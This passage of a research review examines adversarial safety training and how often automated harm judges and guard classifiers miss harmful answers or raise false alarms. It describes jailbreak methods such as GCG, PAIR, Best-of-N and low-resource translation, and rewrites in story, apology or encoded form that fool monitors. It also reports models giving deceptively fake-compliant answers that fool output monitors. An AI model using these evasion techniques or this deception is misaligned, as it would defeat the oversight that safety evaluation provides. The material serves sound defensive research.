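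The kind of prompts used in training seems to matter more than their number. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) varied the training prompts for each harmful behavior and tested the model with their strongest attack. The model resisted 46% of attacks after training on one well-chosen prompt per behavior, and 78% after training on the 16 prompts most likely to draw out the harmful answer. With the 16 least likely, it resisted only 39%. These figures may overstate the protection against unrelated attacks, because the attack used the same method that had generated the training prompts. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that a quarter to a half of its attack samples usually worked about as well as all of them. Kang and colleagues chose 100 training attacks to cover the model's internal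 activations widely, and the model refused 498 of 2,000 test prompts, compared with 461 when the attacks were chosen at random.

Studies disagree on how far training carries over to new kinds of prompt. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety tuning on three categories of unfinished prompt increased vulnerability to most other categories. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b resisted combined attacks less well than single ones, but they used only 70 prompts. By contrast, *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defense that adjusts selected parts of a model's attention mechanism, rejected 96.4% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests alone, and 96.6% after training on three kinds of attack prompt. Perhaps the method acts on features that plain and disguised requests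 share, which would be consistent with the overlap Kang and colleagues found.

Yu and colleagues used GRPO, which these training experiments did not. They sorted automatically generated attacks into 120 types, by category of harm and style of attack. In one run, the stored attacks covered about 35% of the types, and prompts from a public adversarial set succeeded against the finished policy 15.0% of the time. When they rewarded the attacker for variety, coverage reached 100% and the success rate fell to 6.8%. High coverage was not enough by itself. A run that reached 99% coverage but never repeated earlier attacks ended at 16.0%, partly because the policy lost some of its resistance to them.

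Each of these results comes from a single run, and the training judge also decided which test answers were harmful. The comparison therefore shows the effect of prompt coverage only on harm that this judge recognizes. Yu and colleagues also tried attacks that spread a request over several exchanges, using ten strategies for each harmful behavior. At least one strategy worked for 79.1% of the behaviors, down from 94.9% before training. Training had used only single exchanges, so missing prompts are a likely cause of the remaining failures, but adding longer conversations would help only if the judge could recognize harm spread across them.

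## How often automated judges are wrong and how much they disagree

To sort a trained model's failures by cause, people must find the harmful answers that a judge passes. Researchers also rely on people to measure a judge's errors. They have people and the judge label the same answers, then compare the labels.

### Measures of error and agreement

Suppose people label 1,000 answers and call 50 of them harmful. A judge then labels the same answers.

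| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (50) | 30 | 20 |
| Harmless (950) | 30 | 920 |

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 answers, 50 of them harmful, and flags 30 of the harmful answers and 30 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is the share of harmful answers it fails to flag, 20 of 50, or 40%. Many papers instead report recall, the share of harmful answers it flags, which is 60%. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless answers it flags, 30 of 950, or about 3%. Its precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, 30 of 60, or 50%.

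The judge's accuracy, the share of all answers it labels correctly, is 95%. A judge that passed every answer would also be 95% accurate, but its miss rate would be 100%.

Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.95. People call 5% of the answers harmful and the judge flags 6%, so unrelated verdicts would agree with probability $p_e = 0.05 \times 0.06 + 0.95 \times 0.94 = 0.896$. Kappa is therefore 0.52, on a scale where perfect agreement scores 1 and the judge that passes everything scores 0.

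If a judge returns a score, researchers can also compute the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher for harm than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. If the judge above returns only yes or no, the harmful answer scores higher in 27,600 of the 47,500 possible pairs and ties in 19,300, so the AUROC is 0.78.

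AUROC is the most relevant metric for training because it measures how the judge ranks answers. But it usually pools answers to many prompts, while GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. A judge that gives high harm scores to everything about weapons could have a mediocre AUROC and still rank every harmful answer below a refusal of the same request.

### High accuracy with many misses

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven guard classifiers on 35,508 answers that four open models gave to disguised harmful requests in Chinese. About 20% of the answers with a clear label were unsafe. The table shows miss rates calculated from the published recall and adds a judge that passes everything.

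| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 36.5% | 12.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed answers counted as unsafe | 39.8% | 14.9% | 80.1% |
| MD-Judge | 53.2% | 7.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed answers counted as safe | 54.6% | 6.8% | 83.6% |
| PolyGuard | 56.5% | 68.9% | 33.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.9% | 8.1% | 82.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 74.3% | 5.7% | 80.7% |
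| WildGuard | 76.9% | 3.1% | 82.1% |
| Passing everything | 100% | 0% | 79.9% |

Every judge except PolyGuard is between 80% and 84% accurate, at most four points better than passing everything, but their miss rates range from 37% to 77%. WildGuard missed the most. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* used WildGuard to get its figure of 98.1% safe answers. WildGuard may have missed much less there, because the requests were different, but the figure alone cannot rule out many misses.

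Disagreement between judges becomes a bigger problem as training makes harmful answers rarer. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) used two judges, Llama Guard and one based on a DeepSeek model, to label a trained model's answers to 400 HarmBench requests. They agreed on 361, or 90%, but the second judge rated safe 26 of the 62 answers that Llama Guard flagged, or 42%. The measured benefit of training also depended on the judge. By Llama Guard's labels, 252 answers had changed from unsafe to safe. The second judge confirmed only 146 of those changes. It rated 246 of the new answers safe, but it had also rated at least 100 of the old ones safe.

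Published error rates can also use the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7% for its judge, but both are shares of all 270 answers checked. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that people labeled about 195 of those answers harmful. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the harmful answers (26 of about 195) and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones (10 of about 75).

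### Error rates change with the test set

YuFeng-XGuard did much better in another test. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *TRACE* that the eight-billion-parameter version missed 10.6% of unsafe final answers and had a false-alarm rate of 14.8%. The 5,000 answers, in English and Chinese, came from two small models and from copies of those models edited to stop refusing. Such copies may state harmful content more openly, which would make it easier to detect. Among the 18 guard classifiers tested, Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had higher miss rates than false-alarm rates, while Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma showed the reverse.

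In both studies, language models supplied most of the reference labels. Wu, Chen and colleagues used a majority vote of three models. Yang and colleagues used three models, with a fourth to settle disagreements. Experts checked 20% of their unanimous cases and a larger share of the rest. If the labeling models and the tested judge miss the same harm, the test counts that harm as safe and understates the judge's miss rate.

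Developers' own tests have similar limits. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a comparison in which 354 and 339 of 2,756 harmful items were missed, or about 13% and 12%. In the same report, only 6.5% of a set of 945 answers were harmful, so 15 more false alarms and one more miss under a second test setup lowered the measured precision from 0.689 to 0.568. Developers also choose how confident a judge must be to flag something. The tests in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) required a confidence of 0.5 for prompts but 0.8 for answers.

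False-alarm rates vary even more. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma-9B flagged an average of less than 0.3% of items across five ordinary harmless datasets. *Exstill* (2026), a vendor's report on its own guard classifiers, tested rival models on the hard part of OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that sound alarming. Llama Guard 4 flagged 10.6% of them, Qwen3Guard-4B 82.2% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 90.5%. A judge that causes little over-refusal on everyday requests may therefore still cause a great deal on borderline ones.

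### Near-chance accuracy on attack outputs

The most pessimistic results come from a study of attacks. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, took 100 HarmBench requests and put them to four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. They used five methods of attack:

- direct requests, sampled repeatedly
- GCG, which adds an optimized string of tokens to the request
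- GCG-REINFORCE, which optimizes that string using a judge's score
- PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request
- Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the text and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful

People rated 6,642 of the resulting answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers rated 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labelers for the rest. They reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether an answer was harmful.

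They then compared the verdicts of four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) with the human labels. The main comparison used 2,746 answers. Half the answers for each pairing of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama's answers and 58% for Gemma-27B's. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so changing its threshold would not have helped much.

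However, people labeled only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Schwinn and colleagues did this because most attempts fail, and labeling all the refusals would have used up their budget. StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on the balanced set, however accurate it is on ordinary answers, because it flagged every answer in the set. Any judge that makes similar decisions would also score near 50%. The study therefore shows that these judges do badly on answers that StrongREJECT has already flagged, which is a harder task than judging answers in general.

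The selection also means the study mostly measures false alarms. It can show whether the four judges miss harm that StrongREJECT caught, but the labelers never saw the harm that StrongREJECT missed, so the overall rate of missed harm is unknown.

Of the 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful, people judged 5,205 (78%) harmless and 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper swaps the two percentages, but its counts fit its remark that higher ratings were less common. Repeated sampling helps explain the high share of false alarms. Best-of-N can make 10,000 attempts at one request, so a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would produce about ten false alarms even if the model never gave a harmful answer. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate by the judge's scores, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

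The most important finding for missed harm is that judges tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. On some requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Schwinn and colleagues built a set called JudgeStressTest from 971 answers that at most one judge had labeled correctly. To check whether such answers are hard for judges in general, they tested each judge on the answers that the other three had all labeled wrongly. If the judges' errors were unrelated, each judge would be about as accurate as usual, but for three of the four, accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30%.

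### Disagreement between judges

Comparing judges requires no human labels, but a disagreement shows only that at least one of them is wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) asked six general language models yes/no questions about answers from GPT-4o-mini. The questions covered six criteria: whether the answer was safe, was helpful, refused, explained its decision, gave warnings, and took account of the user's culture. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, but works for more than two raters.

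For 300 English answers about regulated advice, such as finance, and automated decisions, the judges' safety verdicts matched 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, differed from the rest by rating most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. A simplified example shows how one outlier can produce both high agreement and a negative alpha. If five judges pass every answer and a sixth flags 80% of them, the judges agree in 73% of comparisons, yet alpha is about −0.15.

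For 56 answers about violence, crime and similar subjects, alpha was 0.60 on safety and 0.90 on refusal. GPT-4o-mini mostly refused these requests or gave standard disclaimers, so the judges agreed largely about refusals. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well they recognize violent content.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used PandaGuard, their framework for testing attacks and defenses, to compare four judges on answers from 49 models. One judge was a simple rule that counts an attack as successful unless the answer begins with a listed refusal phrase. The others were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, which rated answers from 1 to 10, with only a 10 counting as success. Agreement between the rule and the language models was low, with kappa between 0.071 and 0.126. The rule and the language models partly measured different things, since an answer can avoid refusing without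 fully carrying out the harmful request. But agreement among the three language models was also only moderate, even though they had the same instructions. The judges agreed more on sexual content and harassment than on hacking and economic harm.

Judges can disagree on single answers without changing a study's conclusion. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three other judges agreed with Qwen3Guard-4B on 85% to 91% of 467 answers to harmful requests. All four still put the tested defense's harmful compliance rate between 2.0% and 2.8%. This supports the comparison, but all four judges could have missed the same harm.

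### Disagreement between people

Human labels contain errors too, and these errors matter most when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and people mislabel 5% of the harmful answers and 5% of the harmless ones. They would label 140 answers harmful, 95 correctly and 45 wrongly. A perfect judge would call those 45 harmless, so it would appear to miss 32% of the harmful answers.

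How much people disagree depends on which answers they judge. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two people checked the labels of 128 items in a training set for guard models and between them disputed only one. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached a kappa of 0.69 when they labeled answers independently. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) deliberately included many answers on which automated judges had disagreed. After two raters settled their differences, only 132 of 240 answers were clearly safe or clearly harmful, and the rest were ambiguous or only partly complied. Even on the clear answers, GPT-4o matched the human label 78% of the time and Llama Guard 77%.

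Sometimes judges disagree about what counts as harm. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks for a translation of a sentence that praises smoking and dismisses its dangers. Their policy counts a faithful translation as unsafe. YuFeng-XGuard rated it safe, which the test records as missed harm, but many people would call the translation harmless. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that datasets and guard models often define categories of harm in incompatible ways, so it compares only their overall verdicts.

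Some judges agree closely with people. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator on whether 185 answers gave usable harmful content. The judge also received the original harmful request. The check used only one annotator, but it suggests that near-chance accuracy is not typical of a strong judge with a clear question.

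### Which errors limit safety training

False alarms and missed harm affect the policy differently. Suppose a policy gives six helpful answers and two refusals to a harmless request, and the reward depends only on safety. If the judge wrongly flags all six helpful answers, the refusals get an advantage of +1.73 and the helpful answers −0.58, so training pushes the policy towards over-refusal. Yang and colleagues measured a different kind of false alarm, on safe answers to harmful requests. Those errors would teach the policy to refuse such requests outright rather than offer safe help.

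The harm a judge misses limits what the policy learns to refuse, but the miss rate alone does not determine by how much. Suppose a judge has a 40% chance of missing each harmful answer, regardless of the type of harm. Harmful answers then receive an average reward of 0.4, while refusals receive 1. In a group with three refusals and five harmful answers, the judge would miss all five only about 1% of the time, so training would still push towards refusal, though with more noise.

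Another judge could have the same 40% miss rate because it misses all harm of certain kinds and catches everything else. Training with that judge would never push the policy to refuse those kinds of harm. Yang and colleagues' results look more like this second case, since all seven judges missed most of the harm in two forms of disguise.

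## The languages, formats and attacks in which judges miss harm

Researchers can test whether a judge misses harm more often in certain kinds of answer by keeping the harmful content the same and changing one other thing, such as the language or style. If the judge then misses much more harm, it probably has a blind spot. These tests are rarely perfect, because a translation may alter the meaning and a new set of attack prompts may differ from the old one in several ways at once.

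### Reward models across languages

For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated an English test of reward models into 23 languages with Google Translate, then removed items that human checkers found badly translated or too specific to English. Each item contains a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and the reward model is correct if it scores the better answer higher. GRPO depends on the same kind of ranking, so the results are directly relevant to training.

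On the 736 safety items, the ten best reward models were on average 6 points less accurate in other languages than in English. BTRM Qwen 2 7B lost 11.7 points, while Llama 3 70B gained 2.9. Across all subjects, general language models prompted to act as judges lost about 3 points, and models trained on preferences lost more than 8. The prompted models' advantage was less clear for safety, where one of them, Command R+, lost 9.6 points and one trained reward model, URM Llama 3.1 8B, lost only 3.4.

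A loss of 6 points would weaken the push towards refusal without removing it. But this is an average, and a model could still rank nearly all pairs wrongly for one kind of harm in one language. The average also combines missed harm with failures to mark down needless refusals, which are the worse answer in some of the safety items. The 23 languages leave out Swahili, Hausa and others with much less text for models to learn from.

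### Guard classifiers across languages

Guard classifiers vary much more. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them on two sets of harmful prompts, MultiJail and XSafety, in English and other languages. The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall and precision into one number out of 100.

| Classifier | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other languages | XSafety, English | XSafety, other languages |
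|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 91 | 38 | 69 | 17 |
| DuoGuard | 89 | 42 | 61 | 26 |
| Aegis | 91 | 80 | 67 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80 | 78 | 61 | 26 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 94 | 86 | 72 | 35 |

MD-Judge lost more than half its score on both MultiJail and XSafety. Llama Guard 3 lost almost nothing on MultiJail but more than half its score on XSafety, so a good result on one multilingual test does not show that a judge works in those languages generally. Automated classifiers labeled these prompts, and labeling errors may account for part of the lower scores.

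F1 does not separate missed harm from false alarms, but Kumar and colleagues also report recall on sets that contain only toxic or unsafe text. DuoGuard, a small multilingual classifier, caught 94% of the English set, 9% of the Thai and less than 1% of the Ukrainian. MD-Judge caught 68% of the English, 1% of the Thai and 6% of the Ukrainian. The three sets contain different texts, but differences in content seem unlikely to explain a fall from 94% to less than 1%.

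A judge's list of supported languages is a poor guide to where it will miss harm. PolyGuard was trained on data that included Thai but not Ukrainian, yet it caught only 46% of the Thai set and 65% of the Ukrainian one.

Some users mix languages within one message, which also affects judges unevenly. On one set of prompts, mixing languages lowered MD-Judge's F1 from 91 to 50 but left Llama Guard 3 near 80. On another set, MD-Judge scored 83 in English, 74 on mixed text and 43 on full translations. The English words left in the mixed text may have been enough for MD-Judge to recognize the subject.

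Other results are more encouraging. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) trained a guard classifier of about half a billion parameters in 13 languages and tested it in 11 low-resource languages left out of its training. Its average F1 over six translated test sets was 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in those 11 languages. Most of the test sets contain prompts, but one was made to compare judges of model answers. On that set, the classifier scored 88.7 in English and between 82.4 and 89.2 in the 11 languages.

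Bansal and Mishra chose the training languages by grouping 100 languages by how similarly an existing multilingual model represents them. A classifier trained only in Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, slightly above the 85.6 of a classifier trained in Sindhi. A judge can thus recognize harm in a language for which its developers supplied no examples, at least if they supplied some in a related language. But machine translation produced both the training data and the tests, and translated text may be easier to classify than text written by native speakers.

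### Prompted language models as multilingual judges

Large general models understand more languages than most guard classifiers, but the evidence on them as judges is mixed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. They gave two open models translated prompts in ten languages and compared a language-model judge's verdicts on the answers with those of human annotators. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed on at most 5% in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili.

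This order does not follow the amount of text available in each language, since the judge did far worse in Japanese than in Kiswahili. One reason may be that the models wrote different answers in each language, so the judge faced easier cases in some than in others. Most languages also had few annotators.

The judge and the annotators disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted. In one example, a user asked about a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the annotator thought its tone and detail encouraged the test. By the annotators' standard, the judge missed harm in such answers, and this happened in English too.

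Translating the same answer into several languages isolates the effect of language more cleanly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the answers described earlier into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, and checked whether each of the six judges gave the same safety verdict in every version. For answers about violence and crime, chance-corrected agreement between versions ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, depending on the judge. It was often lower for regulated advice, where most judges rated nearly everything safe. The study had no correct labels, so an inconsistent verdict could be missed harm in one language or a false alarm in another.

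Model judges have often agreed with people when the two were compared directly. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of models that read both text and images, GPT-5 and a Qwen guard model agreed with human evaluators on 93.4% and 92.6% of answers across ten languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o's agreement with bilingual annotators across 12 South Asian languages was lower but still well above chance, with a kappa of about 0.64. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 94% agreement between people and a majority vote of three models, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers per language.

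A balanced sample like this can make the miss rate look smaller than it is. Suppose the researchers sampled equally from the answers the judges flagged and the answers they passed, and people disagreed with 6% of the labels in each group. If the judges flag 50 of every 1,000 answers in actual use, 47 of those 50 would be harmful, and so would 57 of the 950 they pass. The judges would miss 57 of the 104 harmful answers, or 55%, even though people agreed with 94% of the labels in the sample.

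### Data, translation and culture as causes

The most obvious reason judges miss harm in languages other than English is a lack of training data. A guard classifier learns mostly from English examples, and it recognizes harm in another language only to the extent that its underlying model represents a harmful sentence similarly in both languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), newer guard models are listed as covering between 17 and 119 languages but rely heavily on machine-translated English safety data. The translated data still covers only the harms that English speakers wrote about.

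The way a model splits words may contribute to missed harm. Bansal and Mishra attribute CREST's weaker results in Icelandic to the language's complex word forms, which the model breaks into many small pieces. Characters that a model cannot read are a less likely cause. *IndicSafe* found no unknown tokens in 5,000 prompts with either of two multilingual tokenizers, although it did not test its judge's tokenizer.

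Bad translation can also make a judge look worse than it is by making clear test items confusing. Gureja and colleagues found that reward models did better when the translations were better. But the people who checked PolyGuard's data gave the English and translated versions nearly the same safety labels, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.94, so translation probably did not change whether most items were harmful. Translating answers back into English before judging them may not help. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found in preliminary experiments that GPT-4o judged the original text more accurately.

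A judge can miss harm that depends on local culture even when it understands the language. Bansal and Mishra tested classifiers on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set whose labels reflect local norms. CREST's larger version scored 57, Llama Guard scored 27, and WalledGuard, which supports only English, scored 67, so supporting more languages did not by itself improve results. CREST's larger version scored 85 on English translations of another set written for South Asia. In the joint exercise, the judge did not take regional context into account in Cantonese. It also passed answers that encouraged a malicious idea as long as they gave no detailed steps.

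Sometimes the difficulty is the policy's poor command of a language. *AfriGuard* (2026) asks judges of answers in African languages to rate safety separately from linguistic quality, because an unintelligible answer does not necessarily handle the request safely. The judge prompt in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, by contrast, counts incoherent answers as safe. That is reasonable for measuring harm, but as a reward it would score nonsense the same as a refusal.

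### Language gaps that belong to the policy

Many results about languages and safety concern the model that answers and provide little evidence about the judge. In a well-known 2023 experiment described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages raised the rate at which they bypassed a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The judge might still have recognized all of those answers as harmful.

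English is also not always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models, each a model with particular sampling settings, in ten languages and collected 1.9 million answers. Twenty-two of the configurations, including all 16 for Grok and all four for DeepSeek, were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were in particular languages.

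If the judge missed more harm in Bengali than in English, Bengali would falsely seem safer. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people more closely in English (a kappa of 0.96) than across all ten languages (0.80 to 0.83). But Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of answers from the affected models and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource language, so the reversal seems to be mostly real.

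Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, did not use a judge, so a judge could not have caused the difference they found between languages. They measured whether a model gave higher probability to a prewritten answer that agreed with the user or to one that disagreed or refused. Six models favored agreement 11 to 36 points more often in languages nearly absent from their training than in high-resource languages.

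The "reward gap" in *MPO*, a method for carrying safety training from English into other languages, also comes from the policy. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, define it as

$$\mathrm{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

where $y_w$ is a safe answer, $y_l$ an unsafe one, $|y|$ an answer's length in tokens and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. The gap is the policy's own preference for the safe answer, and no outside judge enters the formula. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, with attack success rates of 9% and 57%. These figures show a policy that is less inclined to answer safely in Swahili. They are not evidence that a reward model would fail to tell the two answers apart.

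### The style of an answer

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of how style affects judges. They took 100 answers with human labels, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person then labeled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time. Since the harm had stayed the same, a change in a judge's verdict could be attributed to style.

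Stories caused the most trouble:

| Judge | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench classifier also missed 24% of harmful answers written as news reports. Bulleted lists made little difference to any judge's results. The test included only 50 harmful answers, so the increases for stories amount to 12 more missed answers for the HarmBench classifier and five more for WildGuard.

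For three of the judges, false alarms fell as missed harm rose. This suggests that these judges rate stories as less harmful whatever they contain, and that a stricter threshold for stories might recover some of the missed harm. Llama Guard 3 moved the other way. If the HarmBench classifier gave a reward of 1 for every answer it passed, a plain harmful answer would get 0.12 on average and the same answer told as a story would get 0.36. Both are less than a refusal would get if the classifier always passed refusals, so training would still favor refusal, but less strongly for stories.

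Polite wording can also mislead judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models which of two answers was safer. In one test, the answers were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right verdict was a tie. They measured bias as the share of comparisons the apologetic version won minus the share it lost. This bias was 97 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for GPT-4o and 67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R Plus was almost unaffected at −2, while the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology, at −49.

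The apology had a much smaller effect in more realistic comparisons. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took answers from two models and added the apology to all of one model's answers. That model's share of wins rose by at most 15 points, and with Command R as the judge it fell by 8. The order in which the judge read the answers mattered more, shifting results by up to 29 points. An apology can therefore bias a judge strongly when two answers are nearly identical but only modestly when they differ in substance.

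Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that judges are sensitive to apologies because models usually refuse with one, so apologies accompany safe content in the data that judges learn from. Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably less sensitive to such wording, probably because ordinary test sets contain the same association, so relying on it raises a judge's score.

In training, this bias could lead the judge to score an apologetic harmful answer above a blunt one, though not necessarily above a refusal, since refusals often apologize too. The policy might then keep the harmful content and add a polite opening, producing answers much like those with warnings that the judge passed in the joint exercise.

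### Encoded text, code and longer records

A judge can miss harmful content in an unusual format that it would recognize in plain words. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard on 100 plain harmful prompts and 300 disguised ones. The classifier missed 28% of the plain prompts, 50% of those that surrounded the request with a template, 80% of those that put it in computer code, and 88% of those that encoded it.

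The judges in these tests read only the prompts. As with other disguised requests, a judge that also reads the policy's reply could do better, unless the reply is also in code or encoded text.

None of these studies tested judges on long conversations or records of tool use. Kumar and colleagues note that Aegis and DuoGuard are trained on single pieces of text, so users have to join the prompt and answer into one input, which the classifier may not handle well. A conversation with many turns would differ even more from the training data.

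### Attacks absent from a judge's training

The large fall in Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy on new prompts, reported earlier, may partly reflect a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, more than a third of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A classifier that labeled every prompt harmless would therefore be much less accurate on the new set, even though it behaved the same way on both.

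A rough calculation from the published figures shows that the different mix of prompts cannot explain why Qwen3Guard-8B missed a much larger share of the harmful new prompts. It mislabeled 9% of the public prompts. Even if all of those errors were missed harm, it would have missed only about 16% of the harmful public prompts. It labeled about 49 of the new prompts correctly, so it caught at most about 49 of the 135 harmful ones and missed at least about 64%.

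Two explanations remain for the classifier's better performance on the public prompts. It may have seen those prompts, or similar ones, during training, as the paper suggests. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented harmful requests as ordinary business or research. Either way, a developer who tested the judge only on public prompts would have greatly overestimated how well it recognizes harm.

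The same study found that two of its ten classifiers, Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, sometimes produced harmful content instead of a label. Of the ten, the Granite model's accuracy fell least on new prompts. If a classifier returned no label during training, the program would have to assign a default reward. If that default was "safe", any harm in the response being judged would be missed.

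Other attacks target the judge by changing the answer it reads. Eiras and colleagues tried three changes that left the harmful content in place. Two of them raised WildGuard's miss rate from 2% to 100%. The most damaging of the three raised the miss rate from 4% to 28% for Llama Guard 3 and from 50% to 90% for ShieldGemma. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate reached 24% in the main test and 94% with a stronger version of one change. WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four judges on unaltered answers, so accuracy on ordinary tests did not predict resistance to attack.

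In safety training, a judge's misses matter most on requests that the policy answers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) separates these from requests that the model refuses. It tested seven monitors, some reading the prompt and others the model's internal activations, on 647 requests written at several levels. On the main target, Gemma-4-31B-IT, most of the requests that the monitors caught were ones it already refused, and the results held on Qwen3-32B. A reward based on such a monitor would be least informative about the behavior that still needs to change. This applies only by analogy to judges that read answers, because an answer shows whether the policy complied.

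### Answers that only sound harmful

Judges can also err because an answer looks more harmful than it is. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that seem to comply but are subtly wrong or otherwise useless. The tendency varied unpredictably, even within a model family, and more capable models made such answers more convincing.

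These answers deceived every output-based monitor that Panfilov and colleagues tested, so a model that withheld real help could still have a high attack success rate. This error, a false alarm in this report's terms, may also partly explain why people rejected so many of StrongREJECT's flags, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* mentions such deception as an additional weakness of judges. Weak models can also produce useless answers because they lack the knowledge to help.

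In training, this false alarm might do little damage. The judge would give the fake answer a low reward, and the policy would learn to refuse openly instead. A more accurate judge that scored only harm would rate the answer harmless and so reward the policy for misleading the user. To avoid that, the reward would also have to depend on honesty.

The table collects the main effects. Rows that concern prompts are less direct evidence about training judges.

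| Factor | Judge | Size of effect | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 languages instead of English | Ten best reward models | Ranking accuracy down 6 points on average, from a loss of 11.7 to a gain of 2.9 | Both |
| Other languages instead of English (prompts) | MD-Judge | F1 on MultiJail down from 91 to 38 | Probably missed harm, as the prompts are meant to be harmful |
| Other languages instead of English (prompts) | Llama Guard 3 | F1 down from 80 to 78 on MultiJail and from 61 to 26 on XSafety | Probably missed harm |
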